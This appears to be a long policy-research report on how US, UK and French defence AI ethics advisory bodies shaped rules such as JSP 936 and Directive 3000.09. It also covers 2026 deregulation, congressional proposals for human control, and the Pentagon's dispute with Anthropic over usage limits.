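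Teams can also adapt requirements they cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the added risk. In the cover note, the ministry tells organizations that do not yet comply to understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance". A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarized by Pulse Augur, examines practical difficulties in applying the policy.

The second part of JSP 936 contains the detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk. It is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for developers of defense AI. Outsiders can therefore read the requirement to assess risk, but not the method for determining who has to approve a project.

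### The panel's mark on JSP 936

The best evidence of the panel's influence on these rules comes from its sixth meeting, in September 2023. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) describes workshops that officials and CDEI had held with three project teams. One team worked on surveillance and reconnaissance, another on command and control, and the third on predicting where service personnel might move next. The teams took ethical risk seriously and found that existing procedures already covered some of the principles. They valued the discussions, but the minutes record no design changes as a result.

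The members warned that a project could lose track of its risks when it changed hands, for example between development and operational use. JSP 936 gives the same example and requires the officer handing over a system to ensure that the receiving organization has proper accountability in place. The members also wanted ethical checks to extend into industry, and JSP 936 requires teams to make suppliers prove their competence. The timing is consistent with the panel having influenced both requirements, but moving from development to use is the obvious example of a handover, and CDEI had recommended building the principles into supplier relationships at the same meeting.

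Another match in wording is weak evidence of the panel's influence. The members raised the "abuse, misuse and disuse" of AI, and the foreword to JSP 936 mentions its "use, misuse or disuse". But researchers have used these terms about automation since the 1990s, and the ministry discloses that it wrote the foreword with the help of AI.

JSP 936 contains weaker versions of two of the panel's older ideas. It singles out AI that applies force for "special attention", which partly makes the distinction Moyes wanted in 2021. It also includes the independent assurance that members had discussed that October, but only for large projects, those with significant ethical risks, and teams that regularly produce AI. Even then, the wording is "should", so a manager can decide against it without breaking the rules. The document also contains a weaker version of Taddeo's proposal. Riskier projects need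 approval from more senior people, as her paper would suggest, but all of those people are ministers or work for the ministry.

The panel had no chance to review the final text. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), officials told the members in May 2024 that JSP 936 was already in force internally and that the ministry wanted advice on applying it "rather than taking feedback on the text". The members may have shaped the policy through earlier drafts and the case studies, and the rules on handovers and suppliers make this plausible. The public record suggests that the panel contributed to a binding rule, the second level of influence, but does not show how much.

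### Urgent purchases and new senior officers

At the same meeting the ministry asked how it should buy AI quickly in wartime. Members thought it questionable to accept less reliable systems for the sake of speed. They suggested that designers might have to make a system easier to understand if there was less time to test it. The version of JSP 936 published six months later contains no separate procedure for urgent purchases. Officials may have dealt with the subject elsewhere, but this advice has no visible result.

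Each defense organization also had to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that it manages AI according to policy. By September 2024 there were 18, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. Each organization's board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement on AI ethics, backed by evidence an auditor could check. These appointments put JSP 936 at the third level of influence, because specific people are now responsible for carrying it out. The minutes do not show that the panel suggested the role. Officials described it to members in January 2024 as already under way.

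Some members worked closely with the ministry. At the September meeting, David Whetham, a professor of military ethics, presented a training tool for AI developers that his team at King's College London was building under a government contract. The team had won the contract in a competition, and few people in Britain have the same expertise. Taddeo also received research funding from the ministry's science laboratory. These ties are a good reason to publish members' interests, as the ministry had originally promised, though they are not evidence that anyone softened their advice.

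At that meeting, the members also heard about the new toolkit for assessing ethical risk. They asked for a way to collect users' feedback and thought the toolkit's second stage might offer too many options. The toolkit is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether officials followed this advice.

### The senior officers' first report

In February 2025 the panel discussed AI agents, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2025). The members wanted operators to learn how to disagree with an agent, and saw a need for tests designed for defense teams of people and machines. An official said the ministry intended to present an analysis of the first annual statements at the next meeting.

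In October, the Ministry of Defence published its findings from those statements in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). It said its work on Responsible AI was at a "formative stage". More than half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All of them named a shortage of skilled people as their biggest problem. Some needed more consistent contract terms, and officials were still working out how to turn general policy into instructions for particular uses.

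Parts of the panel's work are recognizable in the report. The ministry recommends Whetham's training cards and stresses teams that combine technical, legal and ethical expertise, which panel members had discussed in 2022. It also accepts that it will need outside challenge to avoid blind spots. The report does not mention AI agents. The ministry calls the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles and says the panel gave constructive challenge on putting them into practice.

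The report is weaker evidence of what happened to actual systems. The ministry says management of ethical risk is "appropriate" to the risks each organization holds, but it does not say how many projects were assessed, referred upward or halted, or identify any system that was redesigned. The senior officers supplied the statements about their own organizations, and the published version contains no independent check. These officers are not responsible for testing or certifying systems, so a statement that ethical risk is well managed could be accurate even if the weapon itself is bad.

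### The request for more meetings

The panel next met on 3 December 2025, more than nine months after the February session. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2025) does not mention the promised analysis, perhaps because the report was already public. Officials were preparing to update the 2022 policy and wanted ideas.

The members again raised AI agents and the need for people to be able to disagree with a machine, which suggests they did not consider the matter settled. They suggested publishing case studies of difficult trade-offs. They also discussed software that helps commanders choose targets. One concern was that several AI tools might each influence a small decision long before an attack, and that nobody could later reconstruct their combined effect. They suggested that future doctrine could cover how to track this. The members also gave advice that favored wider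 use of AI, including a request to give more weight to the ethical risks of not using it.

They also said the ministry could find more time for the panel by holding such meetings more often. The chair asked officials to draw up a schedule. By then the panel's future was uncertain because a reorganization of the ministry had left it unclear who would chair the panel. The ministry has since replaced the panel.

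### Was the ministry losing interest?

Drone Wars UK argued in 2023 that work on ethical guidance was moving at a "snail's pace" while the ministry moved quickly on AI itself. It also thought senior officials were losing interest. The ministry's most senior civil servant had chaired the panel's first meeting, but a lower-ranking director general chaired the fifth, and the gaps between meetings had grown.

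The complaint about speed was fair. After publishing its principles, the ministry took almost two years to issue JSP 936, its internal rules for applying them, and another six months or so to make those rules public. Projects begun in the meantime had the principles but no detailed instructions. But JSP 936 answers the charge that the principles would never lead to anything, because it is far more specific than the 2022 policy and gives staff duties that they can fail to perform.

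The evidence on senior interest is mixed. The second permanent secretary chaired the panel again in September 2023, and it then met every four or five months until February 2025. These regular meetings began during the Lords inquiry and just after Drone Wars UK published the early minutes. Officials were also finishing JSP 936 and had more to discuss, so public attention may only partly explain the regularity. The nine-month gap in 2025 fits Drone Wars UK's original complaint better.

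Drone Wars UK also objected to Whetham's 2022 remark that the principles could not be seen as obstacles, arguing that principles which never prevent unethical conduct are pointless. JSP 936 makes the principles a formal obstacle, because a team may have to seek higher approval or stop work. Publishing how often this happens, even without naming the systems, would show whether the rules constrain teams in practice.

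### What the minutes leave out

The ministry redacted parts of the first five sets of minutes before releasing them. It removed most of the officials' presentation on implementation from the minutes of the fourth meeting. It removed nearly all of the draft policy from those of the fifth, along with much of Taddeo's research and many of the responses, including almost everything said by a senior general. Some of the redacted material may concern allies or military plans, but the gaps fall in the period when officials were turning the principles into rules, when advice could have mattered most.

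The later minutes have no such gaps, but from the sixth meeting on they mostly list points without names. At the first meeting, the note-taker put members' initials beside many of their comments. Without names, readers often cannot tell whether an outside critic or a serving officer made a suggestion, or whether anyone disagreed. Leaving names out may let members speak more freely, but it also hides the dissent that Peter Lee wanted an annual report to include.

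Officials seldom recorded why they rejected an idea. The minutes do not include the reason human control never became a separate principle, or what happened to the proposal for a board with a veto. Ekelhof had doubted that control was a useful concept outside weapons, and the ministry might have left it out for that reason. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether officials considered and refused a piece of advice or forgot it.

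The published record also omits the drafts and the written comments that members sent between meetings. The ministry credited those comments with changing the principles in 2021. This is its clearest admission that the panel influenced policy, but the public cannot read the comments.

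## What survived when governments put speed first

By the end of 2026, neither the Defense Innovation Board nor the British AI ethics panel existed in its original form. Most of the officials who had asked for their advice had moved on, and their successors wanted armed forces to adopt AI faster. If the advice had become binding practice, much of it should have outlasted the officials who requested it, because a directive applies until somebody replaces it and a weapon with a rebuilt shutdown mechanism keeps that mechanism. A minister's speech, by contrast, may count for little once the minister leaves.

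### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since 2025. He wanted an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race. Seven projects would lead the effort, each with a single leader and a first demonstration by its intended users within six months. One, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Another gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

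Hegseth also changed how the department buys and approves AI:

- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- The department will fund AI projects mainly according to how much people use the systems and how far the systems help their missions.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
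- Budget officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which could mean how closely a model follows its users' intentions or how well offices agree with each other. He also thought troops could not rely on models that were months or years old. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department used too little AI in the past. In a September speech, Hegseth drew a similar lesson from Ukraine, where he thought the ability to adapt mattered more than any one type of drone.

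These reasons are serious, because soldiers may die if they have to wait a year for updates while their enemy updates its drones every week. But a mistake can do far more harm in a program that recognizes targets than in one that drafts emails, and Hegseth applied the same preference for speed to both.

The Barrier Removal Board could have the most effect on the earlier advice. The AI Ethical Principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so on a literal reading of its authority, the board could waive parts of either. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews do not rest on that treaty's requirement. A waiver would not change the law of war itself. Hegseth did not order the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders might never learn that it had lifted a safeguard.

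Michael runs this board. Under Directive 3000.09, whoever holds his office is also one of three officials who must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development. The CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit now also report to him. Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee that this arrangement replaced a "fragmented and siloed" system. The new arrangement could settle some of the disputes over responsibility that the department's inspector general found. It also makes one official responsible both for removing obstacles and for deciding whether some of them are necessary.

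### A second meaning for Responsible AI

Hegseth gave new instructions on Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and it must use models free of company usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

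A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its model. It might forbid using the model to choose targets without human approval. The new contract language would prevent the company from forbidding such a use if military lawyers considered it lawful. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic concerned limits of this kind.

President Trump gave a fuller justification in June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. He also wanted to avoid relying on single suppliers and to protect the chain of command. This argument has force because a supplier that can switch off a system during a battle endangers the people using it, and because voters cannot remove a company's executives.

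But a lawful weapon can still be poorly understood by its operators or hard to shut down, problems the AI Ethical Principles address. The "any lawful use" language removes limits that companies set but leaves the department free to set stricter ones for itself. An official could buy an unrestricted model and still refuse to field it until operators understood how it worked. The strategy therefore does not contradict the principles outright, but it removes an outside check, which makes the department's own rules more important.

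Hegseth's instruction on ideology also has little to do with the unintended bias that worried the Defense Innovation Board. If a program recognizes trucks poorly in snow, that bias isn't ideological, and nothing in the strategy stops a team from fixing it. But staff who have just read an attack on "social ideology" might avoid any test with the word "bias" in its name.

Journalists saw a sharper break. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) noted that Hegseth never mentioned the principles, and described the department as "de-emphasizing, if not abandoning," ethical AI. Defense One (2026) counted Responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. His list covers data sharing, security approvals, test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and other policies that slow experiments, but it does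 not name Responsible AI. Including testing may have a greater practical effect, since most of the principles depend on tests to mean anything.

Responsible AI now has both meanings. In its October audit, GAO still defined it as the department's way of carrying out the AI Ethical Principles, then noted Hegseth's addition about usage policies. GAO also noted that the department's 2022 plan had presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people would use systems they trusted. Hegseth kept the name and also wanted faster adoption, but he expected to achieve it by removing restrictions.

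### The principles and the directive

The AI Ethical Principles appear to remain in force. Hegseth did not repeal them, although he told the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. The department also agreed in October to GAO's recommendations on Responsible AI, which suggests it had not dropped the program. But agreeing required little of the department, and most posts in the division responsible were vacant.

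Directive 3000.09 is less certain to survive. In his June memorandum, Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. He also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the new memorandum as reversing several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

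As well as deregulating, Trump used the memorandum to ask for AI systems that were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", standard testing methods, and a test range for national security AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also stressed clear lines of accountability. Several of the 2020 principles have counterparts here. "Reliable" appears unchanged, commanders remain responsible, and "controllability" means the ability to monitor and correct a system, which resembles part of "governable".

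The memorandum weakens two other principles. It bans embedding "ideological bias" but includes no general duty to minimize unintended bias. Instead of requiring relevant personnel to understand the system itself, it orders training on how to use AI and on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. Staff could complete that training without understanding the particular system they use. The overlap between the memorandum and the Defense Innovation Board's principles is weak evidence that the board influenced the White House, because any military would want reliable equipment, and "steerable" and "controllable" are not the board's words.

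Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use human judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive, once relatively obscure, had become central to an argument over the use of AI in bombing.

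Some specialists wanted a limited revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July that people often confuse the directive's categories with each other and with newer terms such as "agentic warfare". Tighter definitions could make the rules harder to avoid, so a revision would not necessarily weaken them.

The Department of Defense appears not to have publicly announced a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the text that took effect on 25 January 2023 seems to be still in force. If so, its two checks on the AI Ethical Principles and its design rule on transparency still apply. An update that removed these requirements would undo much of the board's influence at the second level, even if the principles stayed on the department's website.

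The 30-day target for new models could also make the directive harder to follow. A substantial software change can require a new senior review, so an autonomous weapon that depended on a commercial model might need a review every few months. Officials would have to slow the updates, decide that each change was minor, or seek a waiver.

AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a provision that would amend the part of American law governing the armed forces to require that waivers under the directive be reported to legislators. The requirement would not stop a waiver, but the Barrier Removal Board could not lift it because it would be set by statute.

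### The new American advisers

On 29 January, Hegseth approved merging the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delaying results and promised the new board would work with speed and clarity. By late May the board had 33 members, according to *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

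The new board met in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 to 14 May, in sessions closed to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting*. The Defense Innovation Board had debated its proposed off switch in public. Boards normally close sessions when they discuss secret technology, and the old board had closed some too. Still, outsiders could compare the 2019 advice with the department's policy only because the old board had published the advice and the minutes of its meetings.

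Hegseth also appointed a new Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy, regional policy and the policy implications of modernizing the armed forces. sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026), a reprint of the department's July announcement, lists its 15 members. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first-term trade representative, is the chair, and former senator Norm Coleman is the vice chair. Other members include Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs defense technology companies, and Chas Richard, a retired admiral. The board has existed since 1985, so it did not replace the Defense Innovation Board, and its stated duties do not include AI ethics. It could still discuss ethical limits on autonomous weapons as part of its work on modernization if senior officials asked.

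A third source of advice is Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its directors are to identify the domains that American forces must dominate and the technology they will need. Michael is leading its commissioning. The three co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the arms company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House.

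Musk and Luckey have a more direct conflict of interest than Schmidt had as chair of the Defense Innovation Board. Schmidt's board proposed general principles, while Meridian's directors will recommend what kinds of technology the armed forces need, and Musk and Luckey run companies that could sell it. They also know what such technology can do, which is presumably why the department chose them. The announcement included no request for them to study limits on its use.

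In the same speech, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will put the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star commander. Owen West is on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit to run the command's transition team, Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's timetable of 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

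The team is consulting Congress about the command's powers, including over purchasing. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the team's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Hegseth wants decisions and money to move closer to front-line units, with engineers and operators modifying equipment together. That could bring ethical questions to people who understand the weapons well, as the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets did. It could also conflict with the senior reviews in Washington that Directive 3000.09 requires. The command's founding rules will matter more here than its mission statement, because they could either assign someone to submit weapons for those reviews or make the reviews easier to avoid.

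### Britain's advisory group and targeting network

The British ministry replaced its ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, which had not met by November 2026. The panel's last published minutes date from 3 December 2025. Unless the panel met again after that, the ministry went at least eleven months without formal advice from either body.

The government was also unstable. Over the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, John Healey resigned as defense secretary, and Wes Streeting replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis. The spending plans were still large. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) found more than £5 billion for military AI in the government's four-year Defence Investment Plan and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web.

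The Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. A drone might spot a missile launcher and send its position through the network to a commander, who could then choose between an aircraft and an artillery battery. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defense think tank RUSI, called it a strong concept that could help British forces find and attack targets quickly. Its success would depend on getting organizations, technology and trust to work together.

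Ministry slides on the project, released under freedom of information, contain the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase alone does not show whether the ministry meant routine work, such as software that sorts images and refers uncertain cases to a person, or attacks that proceed unless a person intervenes.

The slogan does not clearly break the ministry's 2022 policy, because a person can provide "context-appropriate human involvement" by setting a weapon's limits in advance. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* found the ministry still using this phrase, which the campaign group called "vague to the point of meaninglessness", while awarding 26 companies places on a program to develop targeting software for the army. The companies are to concentrate on the "Decide" stage, between finding a target and attacking it.

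That criticism is partly fair. A programmer cannot tell which to build from a rule that permits both close supervision and limits set hours earlier. JSP 936 is more demanding because it requires teams to state who controls a system and how. The ministry is not known to have withdrawn it, and the published version has no exemption for urgent projects, so it should apply to both the Digital Targeting Web and Taskforce RAID, the ministry's fast-track effort. A completed risk assessment from either project would be better evidence than the slogan.

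Speed can weaken human control without any change in the rules. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate from the think tank CSET that one AI system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Computer Weekly quoted Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, as arguing that faster targeting would erode oversight and lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of such systems reply that AI can make attacks more precise, and both effects could occur in the same war.

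Bloomberg's investigation into the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, illustrates the pressure to work quickly. According to Drone Wars UK's account of it, officials said staff had matched sites with a library of targets in days, work that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts. More than a thousand potential targets needed reassessment and approval. Palantir, which makes targeting software, maintains that humans select and approve the targets. These facts show why a policy that requires only human approval may protect civilians less as the number of targets grows, but they do not prove that AI caused the bombing.

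### The French committee

The Comité d'éthique de la défense changed much less than the American and British bodies, at least until the end of 2025. It continued after Florence Parly left the ministry in 2022, and later ministers kept asking for its advice. Bernard Pêcheur was still its president, and in 2026 the deputy Pierre Pribetich still used its distinction between SALA and SALIA to explain French policy.

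Members who joined when the committee launched in January 2020 would reach its six-year limit around the start of 2026. By choosing their successors, a minister could make the committee more or less critical without changing its powers.

France is also a weaker test of durability. French ministers wanted more military AI too, but they did not publicly redefine the committee's terms or merge it into another body. The committee had also left the armed forces considerable freedom to use weapons with some autonomy, so ministers who wanted to move quickly had less reason to silence it.

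### What remained by late 2026

The table separates rules and ideas from the bodies that helped produce them.

| Item | Position in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles | GAO still treated them as department policy in October | Survived on paper |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trump ordered an update by September, with no public sign of a new text by early December | Apparently survived, but under revision |
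| American "Responsible AI" | Hegseth added freedom from company usage limits | Redefined |
| American staff and council for Responsible AI | Most posts were vacant, and the council had resumed after a long gap | Partly lapsed |
| Defense Innovation Board | Hegseth merged it into a larger board | Lapsed as a separate body |
| British principles and JSP 936 | The ministry had been preparing to update the 2022 policy and is not known to have withdrawn JSP 936 | Survived on paper |
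| British AI ethics panel | Its replacement had not met by November | Lapsed |
| French SALA and SALIA | Legislators still used the distinction | Survived |
| Comité d'éthique de la défense | It was active at the end of 2025 | Survived at least until then |

In the United States and Britain, written rules lasted better than the bodies that had advised on them. This is some evidence that the advice was not purely for show, because a ministry that wanted only a temporary endorsement could have dropped the rules along with the advisers. But keeping a rule takes little effort if nobody enforces it. The vacant American posts are more worrying than the merger of the board, because the people in those posts were supposed to help projects apply the principles.

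### Other explanations for the same pattern

Political loyalty could explain part of the American result. The department adopted the AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, during Trump's first term, and Hegseth credited that term with establishing the American lead in military AI. Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum by name but did not rescind the 2020 principles. Officials may have kept them because they still found them useful, because repealing their own side's policy would have been awkward, or because they had forgotten them.

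What happened to the advisory bodies is just as hard to interpret. After a general review of the department's advisory committees, Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with a board that dated from 1956 and had not written the AI principles. He may have had no view on the ethics advice. In Britain, infrequent meetings and a reorganization of the ministry had already put the panel's future in doubt. Officials could have replaced it for administrative reasons even if ministers had not asked for more speed.

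A different president or prime minister might have loosened some of the same safeguards, because technology and war changed at the same time as politics. The Defense Innovation Board wrote its principles in 2019, before the department began giving millions of staff commercial chatbots whose makers set their own rules. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East then gave governments stronger reasons to buy drones quickly.

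Secrecy and timing limit what anyone can conclude so far. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his memorandum, so important rules may be missing from the public record. Weapons also take years to develop. A weapon designed under the 2023 directive may keep the safeguards from that directive long after it changes. If a weapon's developers skipped a test in 2026, it may not reach a battlefield until 2028.

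Contracts would provide a better comparison. JAIC's contract for preparing AI data included an ethics task in every order. Since July 2026, new contracts for AI services should also contain the "any lawful use" language. An investigator could compare orders for similar work from before and after that date. If the ethics task disappeared while the rest of the order stayed the same, the new priorities would be the most likely cause. If officials kept the task and still rejected poor answers, the advice would have survived where it could affect what the department buys.

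## Oversight with power to refuse or delay

None of the advisory bodies could stop a weapons program. Research ethics committees can refuse an experiment on soldiers, and senior officials can refuse a weapon under Directive 3000.09. Lawyers, testers, legislators and suppliers can also block or delay military systems, and investigators can push for changes after a system causes harm.

| Mechanism | Who decides | When | What they can see | What they can do |
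|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Government lawyers, usually inside the defense ministry | During development or purchase | The design, the intended use and test results | Find the weapon unlawful, or lawful only under certain conditions |
| Independent operational testing (US) | A Pentagon director whom the Senate confirms | Before full-rate production | Trials with ordinary troops, including secret results | Reject a weak test plan and report failures to Congress |
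| Act of Congress | Legislators and the president | At any time, but mostly once a year | Briefings, audits and test reports | Ban a use, set conditions or withhold money |
| Supplier's limits | Company executives | When they design a model or negotiate a contract | The model in detail, but little about secret operations | Refuse to sell, or forbid some uses |
| Investigation after harm | Military investigators, legislators and outside bodies | After an attack or accident | Records and witnesses, if they can get access | Establish responsibility and recommend changes |

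### Weapons reviews

A weapons review under Additional Protocol I determines whether using a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses who makes that judgment, and none has to publish it. In Britain, military lawyers at the defense ministry's doctrine center carry out the reviews. The Pentagon has required legal reviews under its own policy since the 1970s.

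The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether troops can direct it at a military target, and whether it causes needless suffering. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, so a rifle can pass even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it. For an AI weapon, expected use has to include the surroundings. A program that reliably tells tanks from buses in open desert might confuse them in a crowded city. The lawyers could approve it for the desert alone, but only if testers gave them results from both places.

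A lawyer who finds a weapon unlawful almost has a veto, because a ministry that used it anyway would be knowingly breaking the law. But these lawyers usually work for the ministry, and states rarely release their findings. There is no well-known case of a weapons review stopping an AI weapon, though there may be secret ones.

An older dispute about lasers shows that a weapon can pass legal review and still be canceled. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that troops could lawfully use lasers against people, despite the danger of permanent blindness. The Army later developed the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that critics said could blind people. The Pentagon canceled it in October 1995, as states meeting in Vienna agreed to ban weapons designed to blind. Campaigners and diplomats influenced the cancellation more than the legal reviewers did.

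### The Pentagon's operational testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. By law, a major weapons program normally cannot enter full-rate production until it completes operational tests, and those tests cannot begin until the director approves the test plan. The director then reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions.

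The director cannot cancel a weapon, but a negative report can make one hard to justify. The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun with a radar and computer that detected aircraft and ranked them by threat for the gunner. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. Operational tests that the new office helped oversee had shown little improvement over existing weapons. The tests gave Weinberger evidence that did not depend on the manufacturer or the program's managers.

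In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45 and to end its contractor support. He said the office was doing redundant work and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The director's legal powers did not change, but the director now has about half as many people to read test plans closely enough to notice, for example, that one leaves out bad weather or enemy jamming. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

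### Congress and the 2027 defense bill

Congress can act on a test report by refusing to pay. In 2022 soldiers tested the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a combat headset that Microsoft was building for the Army. The testing office reported that many suffered headaches, nausea or eyestrain. Congress then rejected the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better model. The Army ordered a redesign. The problem was comfort and usefulness rather than ethics, but the case reached the highest of the four levels of influence, and outsiders can trace each step from the soldiers' complaints to the new contract.

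Congress could use the annual defense bill to set similar conditions on military AI. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 4 June after debates on the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft six days later. The Arms Control Association describes its main provisions on autonomous weapons and AI:

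- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would become law, with added criteria for testing.
- The operational testing office would check that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt.
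- The department would keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- Nobody could use AI to make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft goes further than the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 advice. The board had accepted an automatic cutoff in place of a human-operated switch, while the Senate committee wants a person to be able to take over. The draft also gives some specific meaning to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon has used since 2012 without clearly defining it. Testers can more easily check whether an operator is able to interrupt an attack than whether the operator's judgment was "appropriate". If the senior review became law, a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive.

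The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its ban does not cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. It is also less specific about surveillance inside the United States than some other Democratic proposals. The committee wants the testing office to take on more work just as the Pentagon is asking for much less money to run it.

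Democratic senators wrote most of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, which suggests that such rules can win support from both parties. But they are not yet law. On 22 October 2026, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put limits in the final bill. Congress had not completed the bill by early December.

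### Anthropic's limits on Claude

A supplier can refuse to sell, set limits in a contract, or train a model to decline certain tasks, but one company's refusal achieves little if another will do the work. Google's decision to leave Project Maven in 2018 did not end the project. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

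Anthropic tried to stay in the market and set conditions. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

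The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which left the Pentagon free to keep removing Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic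 might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Neither ruling settled whether a company should restrict lawful military uses. The government argues that elected leaders, legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company should not add its own rules. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) presented the appeals decision as support for Hegseth's view that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could disrupt essential operations.

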